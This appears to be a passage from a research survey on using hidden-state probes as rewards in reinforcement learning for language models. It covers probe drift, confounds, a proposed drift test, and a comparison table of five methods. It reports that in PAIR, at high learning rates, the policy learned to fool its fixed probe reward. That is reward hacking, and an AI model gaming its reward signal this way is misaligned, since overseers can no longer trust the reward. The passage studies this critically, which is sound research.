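Training can also change how the hidden states represent the property that a probe measures. Suppose the hidden states of correct answers start at (1, 0) and those of wrong answers at (−1, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If training moves the correct answers to (0, 1) and the wrong ones to (0, −1), the old probe gives every answer a score of 0 and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A newly fitted probe would still separate them perfectly.

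Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of GRPO and, at every step, fitted new probes to predict a question's difficulty from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. For competition problems, whose difficulty ratings were based on people's results, the probes stayed about as accurate or improved. For GSM8K, whose ratings were based on language models' results, the probes got worse by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

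The researchers also compared probe accuracy with test accuracy across checkpoints, after removing the general trend over training. Checkpoints where probes predicted human difficulty more accurately tended to have higher test accuracy. For model-derived difficulty, the relationship was weaker and negative. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the human-difficulty signal and overwrites the model-derived one.

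The experiment can't separate the effect of the ratings' source from the effect of problem type, because the human ratings covered competition problems and the model-derived ones covered grade-school problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues later had human and model results for the same competition problems, and repeating the training experiment with those would remove this confound. The reported significance is also probably too strong, because successive checkpoints from a single run are not independent.

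A newly fitted probe shows whether correctness is still readable from the hidden states, but a reward usually depends on an old probe. A better drift test would score the old probe on the policy's hidden states, a new probe on those same states, and the old probe on a frozen copy's states, all using the same new rollouts. If only the old probe's score on the policy's states gets worse, the representation has changed, and refitting the probe or reading states from the frozen copy would help. If the score on the frozen copy's states also gets worse, the policy is writing text on which the old probe is less accurate. Both comparisons should use prompts with both right and wrong answers, because the remaining mistakes may become harder to detect as the policy's accuracy rises.

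PAIR provides some evidence about whether probes remain reliable as the policy changes, because its probes stayed fixed during training. When Kim and colleagues used much higher learning rates than in their final setting, the reward reached its limits within 100 steps and task success dropped sharply. They describe the final setting as "slow enough that the policy does not learn to fool the probe" during 500 steps. The reward can therefore be trusted only for a limited time, and finding that limit required knowing the correct outcomes.

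They also report the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last. Of nine tuning runs with PAIR, none performed best at the final step. These scores therefore show the best case, as with the label-free rewards discussed earlier. A fairer comparison would fix the stopping rule in advance, apply it to every reward and publish the whole accuracy curve.

### What five methods reported

None of the five methods below has passed the whole sequence of tests. CLUE and SWIFT were built to select answers, so the training tests don't apply to them. A dash means the results discussed in earlier sections don't include that check.

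| Check | Latent-GRPO | CLUE | SWIFT | RLFR | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels for testing | GPT-4o for the cluster analysis | rule, or GPT-4o with references | reference answers | Gemini with web search; audit without an error rate | reference answers |
| Ranking within a prompt | agreement with a verifier in groups of eight | choice among 64 answers | choice among up to 64 answers | choice among up to 256 interventions | — |
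| Question-only or trained text baseline | — | — | fine-tuned reward model | — | — |
| Separate result for wrong majorities | — | — | — | — | — |
| Altered reasoning or intervention on hidden states | — | — | — | — | — |
| Majority-vote or random control | — | both, for selection | single answer, for selection | single intervention, for selection | majority-vote reward |
| Accuracy during training | after training only | not applicable | not applicable | yes, by Gemini's grades | tracked by other researchers, who found a later fall |
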